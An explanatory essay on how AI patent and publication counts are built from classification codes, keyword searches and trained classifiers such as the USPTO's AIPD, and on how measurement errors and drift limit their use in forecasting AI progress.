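# How reliable machine-classified patent and publication counts are for forecasting AI

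## What is counted, and how a count is turned into a forecast

Counts of AI patents and AI papers are yearly totals of documents that somebody has labelled as being about artificial intelligence. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that neither country's patent office has its own category for AI patents. People who want a total therefore search millions of documents by keyword, by classification code or with a trained text classifier, and different methods give different totals. Governments, research institutes and forecasters cite these totals as signs of where AI is heading.

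In a typical case from July 2026, Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported that AI patents issued worldwide had passed 100,000 in a single year for the first time, reaching 107,279 in 2025. Axios said that patent filings indicate where companies are aiming their research. The number came from IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data. In its own write-up, *IFI Insights* (2026), IFI CLAIMS went further and advised investors to examine patents before betting on the winners of the AI race, saying that patents "foretell future growth". The year in which AI patents first passed 100,000 depends on who is counting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, puts AI patent grants at 131,121 for 2024.

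Public bodies produce such counts too. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD). WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts patents on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and so on) and recommends that policymakers monitor patent data to see where innovation is speeding up. In the introduction to its 2026 report, WIPO promises evidence on "the direction in which the field is heading". The press also reports such counts. Rogelberg's *Fortune* article *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) set Stanford's patent and publication counts beside test scores for AI models, and a Chinese government website carried *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), Xinhua's summary of the same Stanford report.

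### Applications, grants, families and papers

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or using an invention for a set number of years. To get one, the inventor (or, more usually, the inventor's employer) files an application with a patent office. The office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants the patent, and this document is called the pre-grant publication. An examiner checks whether the invention is new and useful, and the office grants or refuses the patent. One invention can therefore produce two patent documents at the same office. The AIPD, for example, covers both granted patents and published applications. AI applications are part of a very large total. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports WIPO's total of 3.9 million applications in all fields for 2025, nearly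 half of them from China.

Whether a count uses patent applications or grants matters a lot. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) gives IFI CLAIMS's worldwide totals for 2025 as 107,279 grants and 209,518 applications. Dividing grants by applications does not give a success rate, because most of the grants come from applications filed in earlier years. The distinction also gets lost when others report the figures. IFI CLAIMS puts "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, at 15% of AI applications in the United States and 9% worldwide. Axios reported the 15% as a share of patents globally.

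An inventor who wants protection in several countries must file in each of them, so a plain count of documents includes the same invention several times. Analysts avoid this by counting patent families, each of which groups all the filings in different countries that protect one invention. WIPO calls published families "a widely used measure of new inventions" and reports a rise in generative AI families from about 14,000 in 2023 to over 37,800 in 2025. Most of these families consist of a filing in a single country. According to *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), a summary of the WIPO report by the law firm Foley & Lardner, only about 9% of generative AI filings in 2025 were international, meaning they were made in two or more jurisdictions. The date used for a count also matters. The same summary reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, holds nearly 3,000 generative AI families,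 virtually all of them filed in 2023 but published in 2025. One company's filings from 2023 therefore make up close to 8% of the worldwide total for 2025.

Patent offices also sort documents by subject, mainly to help examiners find earlier inventions. The most relevant scheme here is the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the USPTO and the European Patent Office have run together since 2013. It is a hierarchy with nine sections and about 260,000 entries (EPO, 2025). Within Section G (physics), G06N covers computing arrangements based on specific computational models, G06N 3 covers those based on biological models, and G06N 3/08 covers the training of neural networks. G06N also includes quantum computing, so a count of all documents under that code includes some that are not about AI. A document can carry several codes.

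At the USPTO, contractors assign the initial codes to every incoming application, and examiners must correct any mistakes before grant. *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that the two contractors averaged error rates of 19% and 27% between March 2021 and December 2022, against a contractual limit of 10%. Those rates cover all technologies, and the audit did not report a separate one for AI. They give some reason to trust the codes on granted patents more than those on new applications. Software also does part of the classification. According to *Patents artificial intelligence tools* (Such, 2021), the USPTO began automatically marking which codes correspond to an applicant's legal claims in December 2020, and *USPTO Hour* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic CPC classification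 among the office's current AI tools. A count based on official codes may therefore rely partly on machine labels, even if the analyst adds none.

Counting research papers raises similar problems, because the same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal paper over a couple of years. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post in a public repository before, or without, formal review by other researchers. Conference and journal papers have passed such a review, and in computer science conferences are often the main place to publish. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, of which some 62,500 were in repositories, so leaving out preprints would remove roughly a quarter of the total.

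### How to measure a label's errors

Some producers label documents by rule. IFI CLAIMS, for example, uses a long list of keywords and CPC codes to identify documents about generative and agentic AI. Others use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples that scores how likely each document is to be about AI. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document counts as AI. Raising the threshold excludes more documents that are not about AI, but also more that are.

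Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, of which 50 are truly about AI. At a low threshold the classifier labels 60 documents as AI, and 40 of those labels are right. Precision is the share of labelled documents that really are AI, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of true AI documents that the label finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

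F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.73. Now raise the threshold, so that the classifier labels only 35 documents and gets 32 of them right.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled AI | 60 | 35 |
| Correct labels | 40 | 32 |
| True AI documents missed | 10 | 18 |
| Precision | 67% | 91% |
| Recall | 80% | 64% |
| F1 score | 0.73 | 0.75 |

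The high threshold has the better F1 score but the worse total, a count of 35 when the true number is 50. A count equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so it is correct whenever recall and precision are equal, even if both are low. Precision matters to someone who wants a clean sample of AI patents to read, but the accuracy of a yearly total depends on the ratio of recall to precision.

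Another measure, accuracy, is the share of all documents that the classifier labels correctly. It makes almost any method look good when AI documents are rare. A program that labelled nothing as AI would be 95% accurate on this collection but would find none of the 50 AI documents. Fang and colleagues make the same objection to relying on accuracy for patent classifiers.

### The four premises

Anyone who takes a rising count as a sign of coming progress in AI relies on four premises, usually without stating them.

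1. **The label finds the AI documents.** This fails if the method takes in many documents that are not about AI or misses many that are.
2. **Documents track inventive or research activity.** This fails if people file or publish more, or less, for reasons unrelated to how much research they do, such as a subsidy for filing or a preference for secrecy.
3. **Activity comes before capability or deployment.** This fails if the documents appear only alongside the advances they are supposed to announce, or after them, or if the work behind them leads nowhere.
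4. **These relations stay stable over time.** This fails if a link that held in past data breaks because the law, the technology or the labelling method has changed.

Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a weakness in one does not always make the forecast wrong. A classifier that misses half of all AI patents will still give the right growth rate if it misses half every year. But even a perfect classifier would not help if AI companies stopped patenting their best work, because the count would show the decline in patents and give a forecaster no information about the work itself.

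Capability and deployment should be treated separately, because a count might be a leading indicator of one and not the other. Capability is what AI systems can do, as measured by tests. Deployment is how widely people and firms use them. In Rogelberg's article, the Arena scores, which rate language models against one another, concern capability. The figures for industrial robot installations are closer to deployment, though many industrial robots use little AI. A model can top a test months before many firms adopt it, and firms can spend years adopting technology that was never the most advanced. In *The GenAI Landscape Is Getting Bigger And More Competitive*, WIPO announces that its patent report confirms a move "from early-stage experimentation to large-scale commercial deployment". Its evidence is a count of published patent families, which do not record whether anybody uses the inventions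 in them. The conclusion may well be true, but showing it would require surveys of firms or sales figures.

Forecasting a count also differs from using the count to forecast something else. To answer "How many AI patents will IFI CLAIMS report for 2027?", a forecaster has to guess about filing habits, office backlogs and IFI CLAIMS's own method. The forecast can be right even if many patents are misclassified, as long as the same errors recur, and the forecaster need not believe that patents have anything to do with what AI can do. A correct forecast of this kind is therefore no evidence that patenting activity comes before advances in AI.

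### Griliches on patent statistics

Economists studied much of this problem long before anyone counted AI patents. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990), the classic survey of several decades of work, describes three limits of patent counts. Some inventions are not patentable, inventors do not patent all of those that are, and patents differ enormously in value. Many protect minor improvements worth very little, a few prove extremely valuable, and nobody can reliably tell which are which at the time of counting.

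The survey also gives an example of how labels can mislead. In the mid-1970s the US patent office set up a unit, the Office of Technology Assessment and Forecast, which matched patent classes to industries. Its figures showed Japanese aircraft patenting growing fast at a time when Japan hardly had an aircraft industry. The unit had assigned the "engines" category to both cars and aircraft, and the patents were for car engines.

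For the other premises, Griliches offers a small model. Let R be spending on research, K the resulting addition to economically valuable knowledge, P the number of patents, and Z some later benefit such as productivity or profit. Then

K = R + u
P = aK + v
Z = bK + e

where u, v and e are independent random errors. Nobody can observe K, which is the quantity everyone wants. Putting the first equation into the second gives P = aR + au + v, and this has a useful consequence. The link between patents and research spending, which can be checked, contains more noise than the link between patents and knowledge, which cannot. A good fit between P and R therefore suggests an even better one between P and K. (Griliches adds that this no longer follows if patents merely count some fraction of inventions without regard to their value.)

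Across firms and industries, differences in research spending account for around 90% of the differences in patenting (a median R² of about 0.9). When the same firm is followed from year to year, the median R² drops to about 0.3. Patents are thus a decent guide to which firms do more research, but a much poorer guide to whether a firm's inventive output has risen lately. This is a problem for forecasters, who rely on changes over time. The results come from US firms in the 1960s to 1980s, and adding up thousands of firms might smooth out some of the noise, so the 0.3 does not carry over directly to worldwide AI totals. Forecasters who use those totals still have to show that they track changes in inventive output.

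The survey is a little more encouraging about timing. Patents and research spending move almost together, but firms tend to patent early in a project, and most of the money goes on the development that follows. A patent could therefore come well before a product. However, the link between patents and invention is not stable. Griliches traced a fall in US patent grants during the 1970s to tight budgets at the patent office, which had little to do with how much Americans were inventing. In the model, the parameter *a* had changed, and anyone who assumed it was fixed would have mistaken the fall in grants for a decline in knowledge. Grant rates also varied widely between countries, from over 90% of applications in France to about 35% in Germany.

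Griliches nonetheless concluded that patent data were a unique resource for studying technical change, because few other sources cover so many inventions in such detail. Three decades later, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021) found in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* that the uses and limits of the data were still a core issue. According to *Beyond Patents*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on how scholars study innovation, these limits are thoroughly documented but seem to have done little to slow the growing use of the data.

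## Finding AI patents by classification code and keyword

The easiest way to label AI patents is to use the codes that patent offices have already assigned. An analyst can download every document under G06N and count them by year in an afternoon. *G06N 99/00*, a page on the unofficial reference site Patent Classification Explorer, shows worldwide applications under G06N rising from 3,903 in 2013 to 139,015 in 2023. How well this count measures AI depends on what the offices put under G06N and what they put elsewhere.

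### What G06N covers

The code G06N is used in both the International Patent Classification (IPC), which WIPO maintains, and the newer Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which builds on the IPC with finer subdivisions. WIPO's *G06N Computing arrangements based on specific computational models* (2025) gives a date for every IPC group, and USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) explains what belongs in each CPC group. G06N has five substantive groups, plus a residual one (G06N 99) for anything that does not fit.

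| Group | Official subject | AI content | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| G06N 3 | Biological models | Neural networks, genetic algorithms | DNA computers, living neurons on chips, virtual worlds |
| G06N 5 | Knowledge-based models | Expert systems, knowledge graphs, automated reasoning | Shortest-path search, branch-and-bound optimisation |
| G06N 7 | Other mathematical models | Bayesian networks, Markov models, fuzzy logic | Chaos models |
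| G06N 10 | Quantum computing | Quantum machine learning | Qubits, quantum circuits, error correction |
| G06N 20 | Machine learning | Support vector machines, ensembles of models | Very little |

Group 3 matters most today. It covers neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units whose connections adjust during training. Separate subgroups cover their architecture (3/04), hardware (3/06) and training (3/08). The transformer, the network design behind current large language models, has no code of its own. The USPTO places it in G06N 3/045, "combinations of networks", along with Siamese networks, mixtures of experts and plain ensembles. An analyst therefore cannot count language models by code alone. Some older designs do have their own subgroups, including the neocognitron, from around 1980, and adaptive resonance theory, which the USPTO describes as obsolete.

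Group 3 also covers genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and recombine them. Most definitions of AI include the methods described so far, but the group extends to computers that use DNA molecules to solve a problem, and the USPTO's examples of "artificial life" include robotic pets, virtual reality and the metaverse.

In group 5, the difficulty is more about how to define AI. Expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, were central to AI in the 1980s. G06N 5/01 covers methods of searching through possible solutions, and the USPTO's examples include decision trees, "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" and shortest-path algorithms. A program that plans delivery routes could belong here. Some AI textbooks would include such a program, but hardly anyone who reads a headline about AI patents would think of it.

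Fuzzy logic, in group 7, raises the same problem. It lets a statement be partly true, so a controller can treat water as fairly warm instead of choosing between hot and cold. TREA's *Computer systems based on specific computational models*, a listing of patents by code, shows a University of Washington patent from July 2025 under G06N. The patent is for a fuzzy-logic alarm for an intravenous pump or catheter.

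The quantum computing patents in group 10 are the easiest false positives to remove, because an analyst can leave out the whole group. This also removes quantum machine learning, which the USPTO puts in G06N 10/60, but that loss is probably small compared with the gain in precision.

Group G06N 20 is much narrower than its title, "Machine learning", suggests. The USPTO tells classifiers to put learning methods within neural networks only in G06N 3/08. If they follow this instruction, a count of patents under G06N 20 leaves out those on training neural networks, the technique behind most of the progress in AI since 2012.

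### AI inventions under other codes

A G06N count also misses some AI patents because the classification rules deliberately exclude them. According to the USPTO's definitions, inventions "just using neural networks with no description of the neural network itself" belong only in their field of application. The same rule applies to inventions that merely use fuzzy logic, Bayesian or Markov models, or evolutionary algorithms. If a company uses a standard network to find tumours in scans, and its invention lies in how it prepares the images, the patent should have a medical or imaging code and no G06N code.

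Such codes are spread across the classification scheme. Speech recognition with neural networks is under G10L 15/16, adaptive control systems are under G05B 13, and medical diagnosis and data mining are under G16H 50. Patent Classification Explorer's *G16B 40/00* shows that machine learning for bioinformatics has had its own group since January 2019. IGE's *Digital Machine Learning*, the Swiss patent office's list of relevant codes, includes neural networks that control the joining of plastic parts and injection moulding. For vehicles, an analyst has to search the codes for driving control, which also cover many inventions that don't use AI.

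Counting only G06N applications could omit a large amount of AI work in image recognition, which has its own subclass, G06V. Patent Classification Explorer's *G06V Image or Video Recognition or Understanding* lists 380,096 applications in G06V and 613,242 in G06N. A G06N-only count misses every G06V application that isn't also coded G06N, even if it relies heavily on AI. The two figures can't simply be added, because many applications have both codes and some G06V inventions use no machine learning.

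The rule makes sense for examiners, who want to find earlier inventions of the same kind, but it creates a bias for forecasters that may grow with time. Inventors describe a new technique at length, but once it is standard they can mention it in a sentence and describe what they use it for. A G06N count could therefore level off just as other industries were adopting AI, which would be a serious flaw in a supposed leading indicator of deployment.

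### How revisions change the past

Patent offices revise the codes as technology changes. The IPC already had a group for neural networks in its seventh edition, in 2000, but G06N 20 dates only from January 2019. The quantum group was also added in 2019 and gained its present subgroups in 2022. G06V is also recent, and Patent Classification Explorer's *G06V 10/70 using pattern recognition or machine learning* dates its machine-learning group to January 2022. In January 2023, the IPC gained most of its detailed subgroups for neural networks, including those for convolutional networks (3/0464), generative networks (3/0475), reinforcement learning (3/092) and transfer learning (3/096). The search methods in G06N 5/01 and the probabilistic networks in G06N 7/01 also received their present IPC groups then.

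A new group starts out nearly empty, and the offices must go back through older documents and give them the new code, a process known as backward reclassification. Until they finish, the CPC scheme displays a warning that the group is incomplete. In the USPTO's lists of revisions, such as *Compilation of Changes to the CPC Scheme Between 2021.08 and 2022.01* (2022), an "-F" after a project number means that reclassification is complete. The quantum subgroups date from January 2022, but their reclassification was not complete until May 2025, when Cooperative Patent Classification's *CPC Notice of Changes 1762* (2025) deleted the warnings.

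If inventors file 1,000 patents on convolutional networks every year, a new code for them starts in 2023, and patent offices have so far recoded 40% of the older ones, a count by the new code will show 400 patents a year up to 2022 and 1,000 a year from 2023. That is a false increase of 150%, and it disappears once the offices finish recoding. Two analysts who run the same query a few years apart can therefore get different counts for the same years, and a database that stores only the codes first printed on each document will never show the correction.

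A revision distorts a count when it moves documents into or out of the codes being counted. The 2023 changes moved documents around inside G06N 3, so they distort counts of individual techniques but leave the total for G06N mostly unchanged. Before 2019, machine learning was in the residual group G06N 99/005. Moving it to G06N 20 did not change the overall total, but a query that names G06N 99/005 would now miss it. The changes to image recognition are worse because they cross from one subclass to another. USPTO's *Compilation of Changes to the CPC Scheme* shows references to G06K 9/00, the old home of pattern recognition, being replaced by G06F 18/00 and G06V, so any old query that relies on G06K 9 now needs rewriting. Cooperative Patent Classification's *CPC Notice of Changes 1728* (2025) finalised the G06F part of that project only in January 2025.

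### Searching by keyword

Keyword searches can find AI patents that classification codes miss. *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D'Alessandro, 2025) describes a well-known early example, the 2019 method of the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern. They divided AI into learning systems, symbolic systems and robotics. They took US patents from class 901 (robotics) and selected parts of class 706 of the old US classification, then added patents whose titles contained a term from their lists for the three areas, and removed duplicates.

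Searching only titles excludes patents that mention a keyword in passing, but titles are often vague, so the search would miss a neural network patent called "Method and system for processing data". Class 901 is too broad, since it counts an industrial robot that repeats one fixed movement as robotics. US patent data have followed the CPC since 2013 or 2014, so extending the series requires translating classes 706 and 901 into CPC codes, as some later researchers have done.

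*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio, 2026), a study published by the UK government, searched the full descriptions of US patents for 41 keywords. It found 65,852 AI-related patents in the first eleven months of 2023. By its count, the AI share of all US patents rose from 5.2% in 2014 to 20.3% in 2023.

One of the 41 keywords is "algorithm", which appears in 43,018 of the 65,852 patents. Nearly all software uses algorithms, so the word is weak evidence that a patent involves AI. "Machine learning" appears in 39,634, leaving 26,218, or two in five, without it. Many of these will mention neural networks or something equally relevant, but the list, which also includes "robotics", is very broad.

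Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio accept that people might debate the exact share but consider the upward trend clear. The trend is hard to doubt, but their estimate of its size is right only if the search was about equally accurate in 2014 and 2023. Their own figures give some reason to question this. The average number of keywords per patent rose from around 2 to over 3.5, which they take as a sign that inventions were combining more kinds of knowledge. It could also mean that applicants had begun to put more AI terms into the same kind of description, in which case part of the measured growth comes from a change in how applicants write.

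### Combining codes with words

According to D'Alessandro, classification codes tend to miss AI patents, and simple keyword searches, which ignore context, tend to include patents that aren't about AI. He proposes a trained classifier, so he has an interest in stressing the weaknesses of both methods. Most large institutions have tried to balance these errors by combining codes with keywords.

WIPO's 2019 report on AI used the best-documented search of this kind. Gojon, Migeon and colleagues (2018), in *Data collection method and clustering scheme*, give every code and keyword. Their search accepts a patent family if it meets at least one of three conditions:

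1. It has a CPC code from a list of codes specific to AI.
2. Its text contains a core AI term, such as "neural network", "machine learning", "expert system" or "fuzzy logic".
3. It has a code from a broader list and also contains a looser term, such as "clustering", "regression model" or "character recognition".

"Text" here means the title, the abstract, the claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent protects) and a short statement of the invention's purpose that software extracts from the description. Gojon and colleagues chose not to search the full text because doing so would have produced too many false positives.

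The search returned 369,211 patent families from a database of about 59.3 million. Gojon and colleagues removed about 29,000 of these (about 8%) as noise, leaving 339,828. Most of the noise came from automation patents filed before 1975, and the rest from subjects such as digital watermarks, database management and advertising. The researchers checked samples by hand for each code but gave no figures for precision or recall, so we can't infer from the 8% how many errors remained.

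Gojon and colleagues published a useful test of whether an English search misses many Chinese, Japanese and Korean patents, which the database includes in English machine translation. They translated a list of core terms into the three languages and searched again. The English search had already found 98% of the results, and most of the other 781 families were irrelevant. This is reassuring, but a direct translation of an English list cannot find patents that use local terms with no equivalent on the list.

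The three conditions count some odd cases as AI. The list of AI-specific codes includes all of G05D 1, which covers vehicle steering in general, so an ordinary autopilot qualifies. The core terms include "logistic regression", a standard statistical method much older than machine learning. Under the third condition, a heart monitor whose claims mention a regression model can count as AI, because medical measurement is on the broader list of codes.

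The OECD published a stricter search in 2020, for which Baruffaldi and colleagues extracted 193 AI terms from leading journals and conference proceedings. In D'Alessandro's summary, a patent qualifies if it has one of a short list of IPC codes, or has a code from two longer lists and contains at least one of the terms, or contains at least three different terms in its title, abstract or claims. Requiring more than a single keyword should improve precision, but the search will miss patents that describe AI briefly and have none of the right codes.

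In September 2025 the OECD replaced that search with a semi-automated one. OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) again combines CPC groups with keywords, but uses a procedure designed for others to update easily. A short summary in Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2025), outlines the steps. Software first analyses recent scientific papers to find new AI terms, then looks for CPC groups that occur together with those terms in patent titles or abstracts. Finally, experts review the results. According to the OECD, the reviewers included patent examiners from Australia and France.

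The OECD used the method on applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor start the patent process in many countries with one filing. This makes countries easier to compare, but it leaves out inventions filed only at home, as is common in China. Taking the keywords from research papers may also bias the count, since companies' patent lawyers may not describe inventions in researchers' terms.

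Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose data many policy reports use, has also combined codes and keywords to count patents. The OECD's review of earlier taxonomies included CSET's Country Activity Tracker, an online tool for comparing countries. For research papers, CSET has used trained classifiers instead.

*Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, an independent study from the University of Maryland's business school, assessed widely used methods for identifying AI patents and found "substantial performance limitations".

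### Three hard cases

Three imaginary patents make the differences easier to see.

- **A washing machine.** Its claims describe a "fuzzy logic" controller that sets the length of the wash from the weight of the laundry.
- **A drug.** One sentence deep in the description says that chemists could rank similar compounds by machine learning.
- **A transformer.** The patent describes a new arrangement of attention layers for processing text. It speaks of a "sequence model" throughout and never uses the words "artificial intelligence" or any other term on the older keyword lists.

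The table gives the likely result under each rule.

| Search | Washing machine | Drug | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| G06N codes only | Left out, unless it describes the fuzzy logic itself | Left out | Counted, under G06N 3/045 |
| Cockburn, Henderson and Stern | Depends on its old US class | Left out | Left out, unless it has a matching US class |
| WIPO, 2019 | Counted | Left out | Counted, by its code |
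| OECD, 2020 | Probably left out | Left out | Probably counted, by its code |
| Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio | Counted if it mentions an algorithm | Counted | Left out, unless it mentions an algorithm |

Most people would want to count the transformer patent and leave out the drug patent. G06N and the WIPO search both do this, and the OECD's 2020 search probably does too. The broad keyword search wrongly counts the drug patent because it covers the whole description. There is no agreement on whether to count the washing machine patent. A researcher studying the history of AI since the 1980s has good reason to include it, but a forecaster interested in language models does not.

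Small changes to the documents alter the results, though. If the drug company moved its sentence about machine learning into the claims, the WIPO search would count the patent, because one core term is enough. The OECD's 2020 search would still exclude it, because it requires three terms. If the transformer patent used a standard network and claimed only a better way of translating legal documents, it would be classified under language processing and have no G06N code. WIPO's 2018 list includes the language-processing codes used at the time (G06F 17/27 and 17/28), but the patent offices have since moved the subject to G06F 40. An analyst who ran the 2018 search unchanged on current codes would therefore miss the patent.

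The OECD's 2025 method should do better on the transformer patent, because recent papers often use terms such as "self-attention". For the drug, the results of both this method and CSET's depend, as with the older searches, on which parts of the document they search and whether a single term is enough.

### Vocabulary drift

The terms used for AI also change. WIPO's core terms from 2018 include "expert system", "data mining" and "fuzzy logic", but not "large language model" or "transformer", which researchers had introduced the year before. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio included "large language model" and found it in only 122 US patents from 2023. Most applications published that year were filed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because of the 18-month wait before publication.

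WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* gives an example of drift in terminology within a few years. WIPO sorts generative AI patents by type of model, using their titles, abstracts and claims. Between 2023 and 2025, patent families on large language models rose from 881 to over 14,100, while those on autoregressive models rose only from 126 to 557. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it. WIPO notes that large language models are autoregressive by definition, and concludes that applicants have probably switched to the more fashionable term. A forecaster who tracked only the "autoregressive" category would have missed nearly all of the growth.

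WIPO suspects a similar effect in its figures for speech, voice and music, which fell in 2024 before recovering to 3,538 families in 2025. Companies were releasing voice products at the time. WIPO suggests the figures may have fallen because many new voice systems run on general language models, so their patents are counted under text.

Drift makes counts for narrow categories like these less accurate than a total for all AI. A patent on a language model usually also mentions neural networks or machine learning, so an old keyword list will still find it. The list misses documents that use none of the older terms, as in the transformer example. This becomes more likely once a technique is so familiar that applicants no longer explain what broader field it belongs to.

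New terms can be added to the keyword list, but many of them already have other meanings in patents. "Transformer" usually refers to an electrical device, "diffusion" is a common process in chip manufacturing as well as a type of image generator, and an "agent" may be a chemical. Older terms were easier to search for. "Backpropagation," for example, almost always refers to neural networks. New terms therefore need to be combined with a classification code or some other context, and searches that use the codes share their weaknesses.

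Old search terms also return more false hits once AI is fashionable, because applicants may add a standard paragraph saying that some step "may use machine learning, such as a neural network or deep learning", whatever the invention is. This affects full-text searches most. The WIPO and OECD searches are partly protected because they concentrate on titles, abstracts and claims, but requiring three different terms does little to prevent false hits if the standard paragraph contains three and applicants repeat its wording in the claims.

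The two kinds of drift push a count in opposite directions. Suppose there are always 1,000 true AI patents a year, and a search that starts with 80% recall and 80% precision returns 1,000 patents. If standard paragraphs reduce precision alone to 60%, the count rises to 1,333. If new vocabulary reduces recall alone to 60%, the count falls to 750. If both happen together, the count is 1,000 again and looks stable, even though 40% of the patents the search returns are not AI patents and it misses 40% of the real ones.

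Updating the list also makes it harder to build a long series. If an institution applies its new terms only to new patents, the count will jump in the year of the update. To avoid this, it has to rerun the search over all earlier years, which changes its published history. A forecaster testing whether past counts predicted later progress should therefore use the figures available at the time, because whoever revised a list in 2025 already knew which techniques had succeeded and chose terms accordingly.

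## Classifiers trained to recognise AI patents

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a search rule. It might well find a transformer patent that uses no term on any keyword list, because the rest of the patent's wording resembles that of known AI patents. But both the labels and the published error rates still depend heavily on which examples people choose.

In *Inventing AI*, the USPTO describes in detail how it built and tested the original version of its classifier, the AIPD (Toole, Pairolero and colleagues, 2020).

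### How the AIPD labels a document

Toole and colleagues started with 11.7 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to early 2019. They divided AI into eight component technologies and trained a separate model for each. A document can belong to several.

| Component | What it covers | Seed documents | Documents labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Models that learn from data | 959 | 149,278 |
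| Evolutionary computation | Genetic algorithms and similar methods | 82 | 39,255 |
| Natural language processing | Understanding text | 1,084 | 131,923 |
| Speech | Recognising spoken words | 763 | 74,648 |
| Vision | Understanding images and video | 803 | 314,575 |
| Knowledge processing | Storing facts and deriving new ones | 661 | 705,012 |
| Planning and control | Making and carrying out plans | 1,451 | 769,171 |
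| AI hardware | Equipment designed to run AI software | 2,659 | 400,547 |
| Any AI | At least one of the eight | | 1,262,041 |

The seeds, the clear examples of AI, came from a deliberately narrow search. For most components, a document had to fall in the relevant part of each of four classification schemes: the CPC, the IPC, the old US scheme and the commercial Derwent index.

The anti-seeds needed more care, since a patent picked at random might be about AI. Toole and colleagues used an expansion method that Abood and Feltenberger had published in 2018, which gathers everything possibly related to the seeds in order to avoid it. It works in two rings:

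- **The inner ring** contains the seeds' patent families, every document that these cite or that cites them, and the families of those documents. It also takes in all documents under any CPC code that is at least 50 times as common among the seeds as among patents in general.
- **The outer ring** adds the citations and families of everything in the inner ring.

For machine learning the rings held 61,079 and 470,598 documents. The anti-seeds were 15,000 documents drawn at random from the 11.2 million outside both.

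The next step turns each document's abstract, claims, and citations to and from other US patents into numbers that the models can use. Word2vec gives every word an embedding, here a list of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. One long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network processes the words of the abstract in order, and another does the same for the claims. Further layers combine their output with the citations to produce a score between 0 and 1.

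A document is assigned to a component if that component's model scores it 0.5 or higher, and it counts as an AI document if it is assigned to at least one of the eight components. The resulting total is very broad. It covers 10.8% of all the documents, and fewer than one in eight of those are in the machine learning component. Using eight models also gives each document eight chances to be wrongly classified as AI.

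### The test on 368 patents

Four patent examiners with experience of AI applications then labelled 800 documents by hand. Two of them judged each document, and a fifth examiner settled any dispute about whether it was AI at all. The sample included 368 documents drawn at random from outside the seeds and anti-seeds. These are the real test because the models had not trained on them.

| | Examiners: AI | Examiners: not AI | Total |
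|---|---|---|---|
| Models: AI | 15 | 22 | 37 |
| Models: not AI | 25 | 306 | 331 |
| Total | 40 | 328 | 368 |

Of the 37 documents the models labelled AI, only 15 were AI (40.5% precision), and the models found only 15 of the 40 actual AI documents (37.5% recall). The total of 37 was still close to the true 40 because the 22 false positives nearly offset the 25 false negatives.

Because these numbers are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 26% to 57% for precision and from 24% to 53% for recall (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The models' accuracy was 87%, slightly worse than the 89% that Toole and colleagues calculate for labelling every document "not AI". Toole and colleagues also ran versions of two older searches on the same documents. WIPO's 2019 search identified 6 documents as AI, 4 of them correctly, and Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's search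 identified none. The classifier therefore found more of the AI patents than either search, but with considerably lower precision than WIPO's.

The examiners did not do very well either, with a precision of 0.348 and a recall of 0.816 according to Toole and colleagues. Both examiners agreed that 31 of the 368 documents were AI, and they disagreed on another 84. The fifth examiner accepted only 9 of those 84 as AI, which brought the number treated as correct to 40.

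The published precision is a little low because it counts a document once if the examiners agreed on it and twice if they disagreed. These experienced examiners made 146 individual "AI" judgements, of which 71 matched the final verdict. Counting every judgement equally gives a precision of 49% and a recall of 89%.

The final labels also depended heavily on the fifth examiner. If that examiner had accepted half of the disputed documents, the sample would have contained 73 AI patents instead of 40, which would have changed both the measured precision and the measured recall of the models.

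### The 2023 rebuild

The USPTO has since rebuilt the dataset and extended it to 15.4 million documents published through 2023. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, replaced word2vec with BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text. Unlike word2vec, BERT takes the surrounding words into account, so "transformer" gets one embedding in a patent on power lines and another in a patent on translation software. The new models no longer use citations.

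The training data changed too. The old seeds and anti-seeds were all fairly clear cases, which gave the models little help with borderline patents. To find harder examples, researchers at Florida International University used active learning. A simpler classifier scored the patents, students labelled those with scores closest to 50%, and the classifier was retrained after every ten labels. This produced 1,147 borderline documents, about 90% of them from 2018. Pairolero and colleagues added these to the training data, along with most of the documents that examiners had labelled for the original test and some new seeds from 2019 to 2023.

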